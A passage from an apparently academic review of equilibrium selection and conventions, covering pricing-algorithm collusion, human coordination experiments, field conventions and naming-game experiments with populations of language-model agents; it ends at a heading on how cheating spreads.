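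The same reasoning applies to collusion between firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs, sell whole units, and face a price of 12 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If each produced 3, each would earn 18, but a firm that raised its output to 4 or 5 would earn 20. If both firms then produced 4 units for two rounds as punishment, that firm would lose 4 in total before discounting, more than the 2 it gained. This threat can therefore sustain the lower output if δ is above about 0.62.

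Wang and Wu use a strategy of this kind in their proof. Firms restrict output until recent signals reveal a departure, then produce the competitive quantities for a fixed number of rounds before restricting output again. The theorem requires that some combination of outputs give every firm more profit than the competitive equilibrium does. Firms must also have a long enough memory, be patient, observe output accurately and use the same f. With suitable learning settings, every stochastically stable outcome is then collusive, meaning that even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest competitive profit. Competing in every round is therefore not stochastically stable, although it is still an equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to what they would earn by splitting the monopoly output equally.

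This is selection in the full sense of the theory, but the waiting time could be enormous. At δ = 0.9, permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma has a total value of 10. With f(V) = V and ξ = 0.1, a player in that equilibrium would explore about once in ten billion passed tests. Scaling f down would shorten the wait but make selection less sharp at any given ξ. Firms would also have to know how the market works and coordinate their epochs and restarts. The number of histories to consider also grows quickly with memory.

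### Pricing algorithms that stop exploring

A simulation can show selection in the theory's sense only if exploration continues and the run is long enough that its starting point doesn't matter. Many simulations of pricing algorithms instead gradually reduce exploration to zero. Each run then stays wherever it has settled, so these simulations show convergence within a run rather than selection.

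The best-known example is a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues of two competing firms that set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table estimating the long-run value of each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and then updates the estimate for the action it took. Each firm's program chose among 15 prices based on both firms' previous prices, which gives 225 situations. The discount factor was 0.95. Prices settled well above the one-shot equilibrium. When the researchers forced one program to undercut for one period, the other cut its price too, and then both prices went back up. The researchers interpreted this as punishment, which would make the high prices a relational contract between the programs.

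Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the study in October 2026 with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but other changes of strategy were often profitable. When they stopped the learning and computed the most profitable strategy against each program, switching to it raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by switching, so the outcomes were almost never Nash equilibria of the repeated game.

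Other tests cast doubt on the punishment interpretation. Forcing a program to raise its price set off the same price war as an undercut. In 89% of pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the recovery would have followed any disturbance. When programs from different runs played each other without further learning, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Programs also had a chance to cooperate with an opponent that started with a high price and used grim trigger, but 77% of them undercut it within four periods.

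Late in training, the programs had rarely explored situations off their usual path, so most of their estimates for those situations were poor. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because neither program tried the profitable deviations. They also trained five pairs of programs until their strategies stopped changing, as in the original study, and the average gain from the best deviation was still 10.4%.

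Newer algorithms reach high prices much faster than Q-learning, which takes about a million periods in this market, or over a century if firms change prices hourly. The algorithms Frick used, which estimate values with neural networks and can choose any price in a range, took about 50,000 periods, or six years. Across 100 seeds, they captured between 10% and 60% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, and 36% of the one-period deviations tested were unprofitable. Path dependence would produce such a wide spread between runs with the same payoffs and algorithm.

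*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with two firms, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Frick puts the increase at almost a third. It is unclear how far this extends to larger markets, since most simulations involve two firms, and theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more firms.

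### Risk aversion in a stag hunt

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents to play a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. Each agent picks up a stag or a hare and then meets its partner. An agent with a hare receives 2 whatever its partner has, while an agent with a stag receives 4 if its partner also has a stag and 0 otherwise. Hares are close to the starting points and stags are in the corners.

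After 5,000 episodes, the most risk-averse agents had settled on hunting hare, and the less risk-averse and risk-neutral agents on hunting stag. The least risk-averse agents earned about three times as much as the hare hunters, and the risk-neutral agents' earnings fell in between. The hare hunters kept more of their earnings when their partners sometimes acted erratically.

With these payoffs the tipping share is exactly one half, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant in the one-shot game. Even slight risk aversion should then favour hare, but in the simulation only strong risk aversion did. The grid game differs from the one-shot game in several ways, so their results need not match.

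Gonzales and colleagues also showed convergence only within the run. They used a single seed, so another run with the same risk aversion might have settled differently. Their algorithm estimates the payoffs and computes an equilibrium at each step, using a definition meant to leave only one. Risk aversion affects which equilibrium the algorithm computes, and the agents do not have to move from one equilibrium to another by trial and error.

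### Algorithms that keep exploring

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) applies stochastic stability to Q-learning. The programs it studies remember no past prices, so they cannot punish each other, and the one-shot equilibrium is the only equilibrium. Without exploration, however, two programs can charge the same high price forever, because neither corrects its low estimates for other prices. With a very low rate of exploration, only a state in which both charge the equilibrium price is stochastically stable. The programs can reach that state from any other resting point through a series of steps, each needing only one exploratory choice.

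Simulations confirm this once Xu and Zhao speed up the learning, but the time required grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor, δ, rises. A program's estimate for a price includes δ times the value of its best current option, so when δ is high, even a bad price gets a high estimate once the program tries it. The program later switches to that price, earns less than estimated and moves back up, which interrupts the undercutting. When Xu and Zhao prevented at least one program from exploring unprofitable prices, the two programs reached equilibrium in a manageable time. Counting mutations does not predict these differences, since the number needed is the same at every discount factor. High prices can thus be a temporary stage that outlasts a simulation of ordinary length.

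Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, come closest to observing selection between equilibria of a repeated game. Their programs play the prisoner's dilemma, remember one round and explore at a constant rate, so they keep moving between strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift, grim trigger and always defecting can all be equilibria in this game. The researchers measure the share of time spent on each strategy and consider only settings in which these shares had stopped changing by the end of the simulation.

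Cooperative strategies prevailed most of the time under some payoffs and learning settings, and defection did under others. To predict which would prevail, Meylahn and Schäfer compare the equilibria by how much better the preferred action is than the alternative. If the difference is small, a short run of unusual outcomes can reverse the program's ranking of the two actions and end the equilibrium. The comparison resembles the test for risk dominance, which compares the losses from deviating. The predictions were quite accurate, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

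They conjecture that the long-run shares are the same wherever learning starts, but have proved only part of this. Their simulations keep exploration at a fixed rate, so the results describe how time is divided among the equilibria at that rate. A different equilibrium could prevail as exploration becomes very rare.

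## Experiments and field records: conventions among people

Stochastic stability predicts how people will behave after a period far longer than any experiment can last. Experimenters can still test the steps along the way, such as which equilibrium a group reaches first and what kinds of mistakes people make after reaching it.

### Team effort

The best-known early test comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 Texas A&M undergraduates played a game in which each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. After each round they learned only the group's lowest effort.

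Everyone choosing the same effort is an equilibrium, whichever of the seven levels they choose. Each person earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 when another person chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that first choices were widely spread, but within ten rounds 72% of subjects had dropped to the lowest effort. The researchers then made effort free, and 84% immediately chose 7, so people evidently understood the game. When the original payoffs returned, 84% were at the lowest effort within five rounds.

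The same subjects also played in pairs with the original payoffs. With a fixed partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend.

Group size matters so much because choosing 7 pays off only if everyone else does too. Suppose people choose only between 7 and 1. Choosing 7 earns 60 cents more than choosing 1 if everyone else also chooses 7, and 60 cents less otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. In a pair, this is the coin-flip test for risk dominance, and neither effort is risk-dominant. In a group of 16, if the others choose independently, each of the 15 must choose 7 with a probability of at least about 95%. It takes only one mistake to leave the best equilibrium, where everyone chooses 7, but 15 to leave the worst, where everyone chooses 1.

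In related experiments from 1991, the same researchers put people in groups of nine and paid them more when the group's median effort was higher, and less when their own effort was far from the median. Almost every group converged within five or ten rounds on the median of its first round. This outcome is path dependent because it takes many simultaneous mistakes to undo. Once a group has converged, five of its nine members must change their effort to move the median, whereas one person is enough to lower a minimum.

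These results fit the theory, but they are little help in identifying which noise rule people follow, because all the usual rules predict low effort in large groups. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination*, varied the cost of effort instead. In a two-person version where each player earns 1 for every unit added to the lower of the two efforts, an extra unit of effort costing c is worthwhile if the partner will match it with a probability above c. For any c between 0 and 1, any effort level is an equilibrium if both players choose it, and models of imitation or best response without noise make the same predictions whatever the value of c. But people put in less effort when it cost more. Average effort in the final rounds matched the predictions of a noisy version of Nash equilibrium with one noise parameter.

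### Stag hunts with cheap and costly mistakes

*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) compared three games that have the same best responses but differ in how much payoff a player loses by not choosing the best response. Players in groups of eight met in random pairs for 75 rounds.

| | Costly mistakes | Medium | Cheap mistakes |
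| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag against Stag | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Stag against Hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hare against Stag | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Hare against Hare | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Loss from deviating alone at All Stag | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Loss from deviating alone at All Hare | 40 | 20 | 12 |

The tipping share is 80% Stag in all three games, so Hare is risk-dominant by the same margin, and a model that only counts mistakes predicts the same behavior in each. But groups moved to Hare faster and more often when mistakes reduced payoffs more, which is roughly what logit choice would produce.

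However, the games also differ in how much Hare's payoff varies. It varies by 5 in the first game, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, while Stag's varies by 45 in all three. Making mistakes costlier therefore also made Hare look safer. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports an experiment that separated the two effects. Raising the cost of mistakes while keeping the relative payoff ranges the same had no effect on how often people chose each strategy. When Hare became relatively safer and the cost of mistakes stayed the same, people chose Hare much more often. So people may have been reacting to the spread of payoffs, which the standard noise rules leave out.

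Groups also do not always end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced subjects coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was risk-dominated. Inexperienced groups reached an equilibrium by adapting to each other, and the shape of the network did not affect how often they reached the payoff-dominant one. How subjects reacted to deviations from an established equilibrium cast doubt on the idea that noise favours risk dominance. This is a problem for the theory's account of how conventions change, since a few mistakes can start a transition only if other people follow them.

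### Repeated dilemmas

The earlier comparison of grim trigger with always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma implied that cooperation can be an equilibrium without being risk-dominant. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether this matters with 266 New York University undergraduates. If both players defected, each earned 25 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. After each round, the computer continued the match with probability δ, which was either 1/2 or 3/4. When a match ended, players moved on to new partners, and each played between 23 and 77 matches.

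The table compares the tipping share of cooperators with how often people cooperated in the first round of a match.

| Chance of another round δ | Points for mutual cooperation | Tipping share | Cooperation in the first match | Average over all matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 32 | Not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
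| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Experience made the differences larger. Between the first ten rounds of a session and rounds 111 to 120, opening cooperation fell from 29% to 6% where it was not an equilibrium. It fell from 31% to 22% where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and rose from 47% to 71% where it was both. But in three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, people cooperated less in the last match than in the first.

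Reducing the game to two strategies was a fair approximation, because always defecting and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, accounted for about 80% of late play. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat plays the same moves as grim trigger, so the tipping shares are the same.

The results support risk dominance, but they do not show a population leaving one equilibrium for another. In the first match, between 34% and 57% of people opened by cooperating. In all five treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, this starting share was already in the basin of the risk-dominant equilibrium, so simple learning from that point predicts the same outcome as long-run selection. On average, cooperation moved in the predicted direction in four of the five treatments. In the fifth, with δ at 1/2 and 48 points, cooperation started above the tipping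 share but averaged well below its starting level.

People were also more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so and, in most treatments, if their previous match had been long. A run of short matches or uncooperative partners could therefore push a group of 12 to 20 people away from cooperation.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found much the same pattern in a larger dataset, pooled from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. By the seventh match, 56% of people opened with cooperation where it was risk-dominant and 16% where it was not. But cooperation varied widely among the risk-dominant games. With δ at 0.875, it was 86% in a game whose payoffs gave a tipping share of about 5%, and only about a third in a game whose payoffs gave one of about 35%. So the size of the basin predicts cooperation better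 than a yes-or-no test of which basin is larger.

### What human mistakes look like

Which equilibrium persists in the long run depends on whether mistakes are equally likely everywhere, less likely when they reduce a person's payoff more, or intentional. A mistake is intentional when the person deviates towards a convention they would prefer. To measure any of these patterns, researchers first have to establish what people do when they are not making mistakes.

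Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, studied people who preferred different conventions and interacted on networks. Of their choices, 96% were best responses to the current situation. The other 4% were not uniform, because people deviated less often when they would lose more by doing so. Deviations also depended on people's recent payoffs, in a way that suggested trial and error, and some people deviated more than others.

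In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) ran 12 sessions at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, each with 20 people and 200 rounds. Everyone earned more by matching more of the others, but Group A preferred to match on a and Group B on b. The game had three equilibria: everyone plays a, everyone plays b, or each group plays its favourite.

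In the first of the three games, Group A had 11 members and Group B had 9. If everyone chose a, Group A earned 57 points and Group B earned 33. If everyone chose b, they earned 43 and 67, and at the split they earned 30 and 28. All four sessions of this game began near the split, even though both groups would have earned more at either of the other equilibria.

More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round, but the population still moved between basins of attraction 5 to 27 times in each session. This is rare direct evidence of people leaving equilibria through their own deviations. Some of these moves were easy, since only three people need to deviate for the population to leave the split in the first game.

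Deviations were clearly not uniform. People were much more likely to deviate when the best response was the other group's favourite.

| Share of choices that were deviations | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, when its favourite was the best response | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| Group A, when the other action was | 16% | 79% | 13% |
| Group B, when its favourite was the best response | 9% | 5% | 1% |
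| Group B, when the other action was | 21% | 18% | 35% |

(The 79% must come from relatively few rounds, since deviations made up under 6% of all choices in Game 2.)

Some subjects said in exit surveys that they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current outcome. Subjects who had deviated in the previous round did so again about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for everyone else. The standard models instead assume that mistakes are independent. If 20 people each deviated independently at the average rate in Game 1, the nine deviations needed to leave all b would coincide about once in 9,000 rounds. They are much more likely to coincide when a few people keep deviating in protest.

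Deviations also became less common over time, which could eventually leave the population at one convention for good.

Lim and Neary disagree with Mäs and Nax about how payoffs affect deviations. They found that deviations depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from deviating, whereas logit choice depends on the difference between the two. The question is hard to settle with this game because, for a given group and best response, each extra person who makes that choice raises its payoff and lowers the payoff from the alternative. Only comparisons between groups, games and best responses can separate the effects of the two payoffs.

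The answer matters because, as in Game B, the equilibrium favoured in the long run can depend on whether people deviate less when they are doing well or when a mistake would lower their payoff more. The kind of deviation also matters in Lim and Neary's third game, where 15 people prefer a and 5 have a stronger preference for b. Uniform mistakes select everyone playing a in the long run, while logit choice and intentional deviations both select everyone playing b.

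Hwang, Lim, Neary and Newton (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, found evidence for both cost-sensitive and intentional deviations. In the contract games they studied, members of two classes each propose a contract and earn something only if the proposals match. For one class to win a slightly better deal, about half its members must demand it before the other class gives in, and each of them loses what the current contract pays until then. The class that earns less loses less, so it can start a change more easily. The contract that pays the worse-off class the most is therefore the hardest to leave. When every way of dividing a gain is available, that contract pays both classes equally.

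Some apparent mistakes come from how people perceive payoffs. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2025) found that people coordinated more often when the experiment drew its payoffs from a narrower range. It attributes nearly half of the variability in behavior to people perceiving the payoffs imprecisely. If this is right, the mistake rate in a game can depend on which other games people have been playing, as well as on its own payoffs.

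### Committed minorities

Persistent deviators can also come from outside. Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, people met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and earned money if they both gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who made up about 15% to 35% of the group and always used a different one.

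Minorities of about 25% or more changed the convention, and between 72% and 100% of the other people adopted the new name. Smaller minorities failed. In one case, a single additional confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

A quarter of the group is enough to change the convention because people remember only some of their encounters. If each person chose the best response to the whole group, they would keep the old name until half had changed, since the two names have equal payoffs. Suppose instead that everyone outside the committed minority uses the name that most of their last 12 partners used, and picks at random if there is a tie. By chance, a few people will meet mostly partners who use the new name. They switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. In a large population, the new name takes over once the committed share exceeds about 24%.

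| Partners remembered | Committed share needed |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 11% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 24 | 30% |

So the 25% figure applies only when the alternatives are equally good and people have a certain length of memory. The confederates also differ from the mutants in the theory because they never go back to the old convention, however much they lose by it.

Later work has found other thresholds. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri, Baronchelli and Barrat, 2022) models people who meet in groups as well as pairs. In this model, a very small committed minority can overturn a convention if people are reluctant to change their views, and the size of the minority needed depends on group size in a complicated way.

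Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, used no confederates. They let people's preferences gradually shift away from an existing norm, while anyone who broke it early paid a penalty. In 96% of cases, a threshold model based on the payoffs correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful, even when members set the penalties themselves. People in these groups knew what would be better but could not switch to it. Helping them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change allowed most groups to switch.

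### Crop shares and forms of address

Conventions outside the laboratory last for decades. If people mostly interact with neighbours, choose best responses and occasionally deviate, we would expect uniform behaviour within an area, different conventions in different areas, and long periods of stability separated by fairly quick changes.

Young and Burke (2001), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, looked for this pattern in Illinois farming. Many tenant farmers there pay the landowner a share of the crop. Nearly all the contracts gave the tenant half, three-fifths or two-thirds. Tenants usually kept half in the north of the state and more in the south.

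If landowners and tenants negotiated each contract separately, we would expect shares to vary with land quality. A half share gives the tenant 90 bushels on an acre that yields 180, but only 60 on an acre that yields 120, for much the same work. Soil quality varied considerably within each region, but the share usually did not. Young and Burke explain this with a model in which farmers respond, with some noise, to both the value of a contract and what their neighbours do.

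Northern soil is better on average, so the difference between the regions may partly reflect payoffs rather than history. Landowners and tenants could also adjust other terms, such as who pays for fertilizer, without changing the stated share. Simple fractions are easy to remember and check, which could explain why contracts use so few different shares, but not why neighbours choose the same one. The uniformity within each region is therefore better evidence for convention than the difference between the regions. The survey covered only one point in time, so it cannot show how often an area changes its customary share or whether mistakes cause such changes.

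In *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* (2010), Suresh Naidu, Sung-Ha Hwang and Samuel Bowles point out that in the standard model, oddly, the people who lose from the end of an unequal convention are often the ones whose mistakes cause it. Suppose landlords and tenants can agree on an unequal contract that pays them 8 and 2, or an equal one that pays 5 each, and earn nothing if they disagree. Tenants start asking for the equal contract once two-sevenths of landlords offer it, but landlords give in only when eight-thirteenths of tenants insist on it. The unequal convention therefore ends most easily when landlords offer the equal contract by mistake.

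If people deviate only towards contracts they would prefer, the tenants have to start the change. The table shows how many people must deviate when each person can meet anyone on the other side.

| Deviations | Landlords and tenants | To leave the unequal contract | To leave the equal contract | Selected in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In any direction | 50 and 50 | 15 landlords | 20 tenants | Equal |
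| In any direction | 20 and 80 | 6 landlords | 15 landlords | Equal |
| Intentional only | 50 and 50 | 31 tenants | 36 landlords | Equal |
| Intentional only | 20 and 80 | 50 tenants | 15 landlords | Unequal |

When many tenants act independently, it is hard for enough of them to deviate at once, so the unequal contract can persist. A union could change this by coordinating them, which is one reason agreements can matter so much for which contract persists.

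Naidu, Hwang and Bowles apply the same reasoning to language in *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions* (2017). In many European languages, a person of lower status used to address a superior with the formal word for "you" (such as *vous* in French) and receive the familiar one (*tu*) in return. During the twentieth century, this mostly gave way to both people using the same form. Lower-status speakers would have wanted this change, which fits intentional deviations better than random ones.

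But wider political changes could have had the same effect by making deference less rewarding or harder to insist on. In that case, people may simply have been choosing their best responses to new payoffs. Experimenters can rule this out by holding the payoffs fixed, but their groups stay together for only a couple of hours, and Lim and Neary's 200 rounds are long by laboratory standards. For historical changes, records of who broke the old convention first, what they lost by doing so, and whether the rewards for following it had already begun to fall would help.

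## Experiments with populations of language models

Researchers can study a population of language models for longer than a human group, which leaves the laboratory after a couple of hours, and they can restart the models from exactly the same point, which is impossible with people. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so researchers can make it a player by describing a game and the player's recent history in a prompt, then treating the model's answer as a move. They can run many copies at once, repeat a run a thousand times, and often calculate exactly how likely each choice was.

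These players adapt only through their prompts. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts to change a model's output, stay fixed in all the experiments below. A player behaves differently after ten meetings because its prompt now contains a different history, and deleting that history would return it to its starting point.

### The naming game

In the naming game, two players drawn at random each pick a word from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave 100 points for a match and took away 50 for a mismatch. Each player's prompt contained its last five meetings and did not mention a larger group, so no player was instructed to get the whole population to agree.

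This is a coordination game in which every convention gives the same payoff. If three of a player's last five partners chose Q and two chose M, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 for Q and 10 for M. These values would be reversed if three had chosen M and two Q, so neither word is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant. With equally likely mutations, a population should spend half its time at each convention in the long run, as with driving on the left or the right. If populations settle on one word much more often than the other, payoffs cannot be the reason.

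This line of research starts with a 2024 preprint that *Science Advances* published in 2025. In its experiments, groups of 24 players chose among ten letters. With three of the four models, the groups agreed on one letter within about 15 population rounds. Groups using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. (Later papers from the same researchers define a population round as having as many two-player meetings as the group has players, so each player takes part in two on average.) Groups of 200 reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

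The letters did not win equally often, however. The table shows what happened when the only options were Q and M.

| Model | Players choosing M with no history | Groups settling on M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, because the groups come to favour a word that their members do not favour at the start. The evidence is weaker for Claude, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

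### Where the bias comes from

The bias appears once players have a history. When a Llama 3.1 player has failed to match either of its first two partners, one of whom chose Q and the other M, both words have the same expected payoff. Yet the player picks M 85% of the time if the more recent partner chose M, and picks Q only 45% of the time if the more recent partner chose Q. By the third meeting, players choose M 56% of the time overall. They then meet M more often, match on it more often and keep choosing it.

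So the bias is partly individual. It lies in how a single copy responds to particular histories that the group generates, and a test without any history cannot detect it. Llama 3.1 had a similar bias before it was fine-tuned to follow instructions, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause.

In other cases the models share a strong preference from the start. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve fairly small open models in groups of 24, with ten names to choose from. Six of the models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest the test could detect one. In the five of these with full records, both agents chose the first name on the list in every one of the first twenty meetings.

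Every player had seen the names in the same order. When each player saw its own shuffled list, those five models needed 75 to 129 meetings but still settled on the same name as before. They evidently shared a preference for the name itself, and the common order had made agreement easier. A simulation of the classical naming game, in which players have no such preference, took a median of 2,076 meetings.

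Irrelevant details can matter even when payoffs differ. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. It would therefore be risky to predict these players' behaviour from payoffs alone. Comparisons with people also suggest caution. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, eight of eleven models matched average human contributions in the first round, but none did in the last.

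### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a way to study much larger populations. A model gives each possible next word a score w and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(w/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. When players choose between two words and remember up to five meetings, only 1,365 histories are possible. The researchers recorded the model's probabilities for every history in a table, then used the table to simulate the players without running the model again.

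The researchers checked the method on 64 histories by asking one model directly, 1,000 times for each history. The results differed significantly from the table for four histories, about as many as chance would produce.

The formula is the same as logit choice, with the model's scores in place of payoffs and 1/T in place of β. The two words have the same payoffs in the naming game, but the model may give them different scores. Mistake rates can therefore favour either word, so Bergin and Lipman's objection applies.

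Flint and colleagues tested eleven pairs of words with four models. In small groups either word could win, because one that got ahead by luck in the first few meetings soon filled most players' memories. As groups grew, one word won more often. In one pair, the favoured word won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs as group size increased. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two players to about 10,000.

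Size has this effect because early chance can decide the outcome in a small group, while the model's own bias decides it in a large one. If 24 players each chose M independently with a probability of 56%, fewer than half would choose M about one time in five. With 10,000 players, that would practically never happen.

In an unlimited population, agreement on either word is often stable. The favoured word wins because a population without any history starts in its basin of attraction, but a population that started with everyone using the other word could keep using it. The favoured word's win is therefore what Binmore and Samuelson call a long-run outcome, whereas selection in the theory's sense is an ultralong-run outcome.

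*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also reports a conflict between the models' own bias and the group's history, in groups of 20 to 500 players. In larger groups, the current majority influenced the models as strongly as in smaller groups or slightly more, while their own bias tended to be weaker. A large group may therefore be at least as likely as a small one to keep an opinion that its members would not choose by themselves.

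### Who meets whom

In the naming games described so far, any two players could meet. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 players three fixed neighbours and ran 432 games on eight different networks. Many groups settled into several local conventions instead of a single shared one, especially on more centralized networks. Longer memory made groups on these centralized networks settle faster, but into a fragmented state, while it made groups on decentralized networks settle more slowly.

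The players' choices fit fictitious play well. Under this standard learning rule, a player chooses the best response to how often partners have recently used each word. Another standard rule, repeating whatever has earned the most points, fit less well. The players are therefore fairly similar to those in Young's adaptive play, who also respond to a limited record of past choices.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (October 2026) used the probabilities recorded in the group-size study to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 players. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two players could meet, "she" beat "he" in at least 95% of runs, but when each player had four fixed neighbours, "he"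 won 71% of runs with 1,000 players and every run with 100,000.

For three of the four models, networks with fewer links took longer to reach agreement, up to twelve times as long in one case. This is consistent with Ellison's finding that selection is fast when people interact with only a few neighbours, because Ellison measured how long a population takes to leave an established convention, while Passaro and colleagues measured how long it takes to form a first one. Neighbours who agree early can help a population leave a convention by spreading a new strategy, but they can also delay a first convention by holding on to different words in different places.

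Local interaction can also help groups agree when they otherwise would not. Large populations of Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "young" and "old", or between "more" and "less", kept using both words when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, populations of every size tested agreed on either "young" or "old". The neighbours had to stay the same, because constantly reshuffling the links removed the effect.

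Smaller groups eventually leave the mixture by chance, and the time this takes resembles the waiting times in the theory. The table shows the average number of population rounds before a group agreed on "more" or "less".

| Who can meet | 100 players | 200 players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone | 955 | 188,700 |
| Four fixed neighbours | 42 | 87 |

Doubling the population made the wait about 200 times longer when any two players could meet, but only about twice as long when players had fixed neighbours. This advantage did not last in larger populations. With 1,000 players and four neighbours each, only 10% of runs reached agreement within 100,000 rounds, and with 5,000 players none did.

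### Overturning a convention

Researchers can test how firmly a group holds a naming convention by adding players who always use a different name. In human groups where the names were equally good, the convention changed when these players made up about 25% of the population. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share needed varied much more among language models.

| Model | Committed share needed to overturn M | Committed share needed to overturn Q |
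| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |

The 0% means that Llama 3.1 players who all started with Q switched to M unaided. Everyone using Q is a Nash equilibrium, but players with this choice rule do not stay there. The instability comes entirely from the model's biases, since the payoffs give no player a reason to switch.

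Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven of the twelve models, and none of the seven thresholds fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. Two models tipped at 20% and five needed at least 30%. The two at 20% were close to the human range, since the difference between 20% and 25% in a group of 24 is about one player. In one run, six committed players out of 24 converted the whole group after 162 further meetings. Bin Tareaf chose this run because it succeeded, and presents it as an illustration of how tipping works.

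The threshold also depends on which word the committed players promote. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured it for every pair of eight emotion words. In large populations of one DeepSeek model, a committed share of 3% could move everyone from one word to another, while the reverse move took more than 63%. Some moves needed no committed players, and others were impossible with any number of them.

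A population can therefore resist one word but switch easily to another. Moving it to an intermediate word and then to the target sometimes takes fewer committed players than moving it directly, as in Ellison's example of moving from coins to cards by way of banknotes. But fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct route.

On networks, the position of the committed players can matter more than their number. Passaro and colleagues tested 10,000 players on a network where a few hubs had many more links than the other players. Across models and word pairs, the median share of committed players needed to tip the population was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. Most models were also easier to tip on networks than when any player could meet any other, although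 Llama 3.1's favoured words were harder to overturn on networks.

### How cheating spreads
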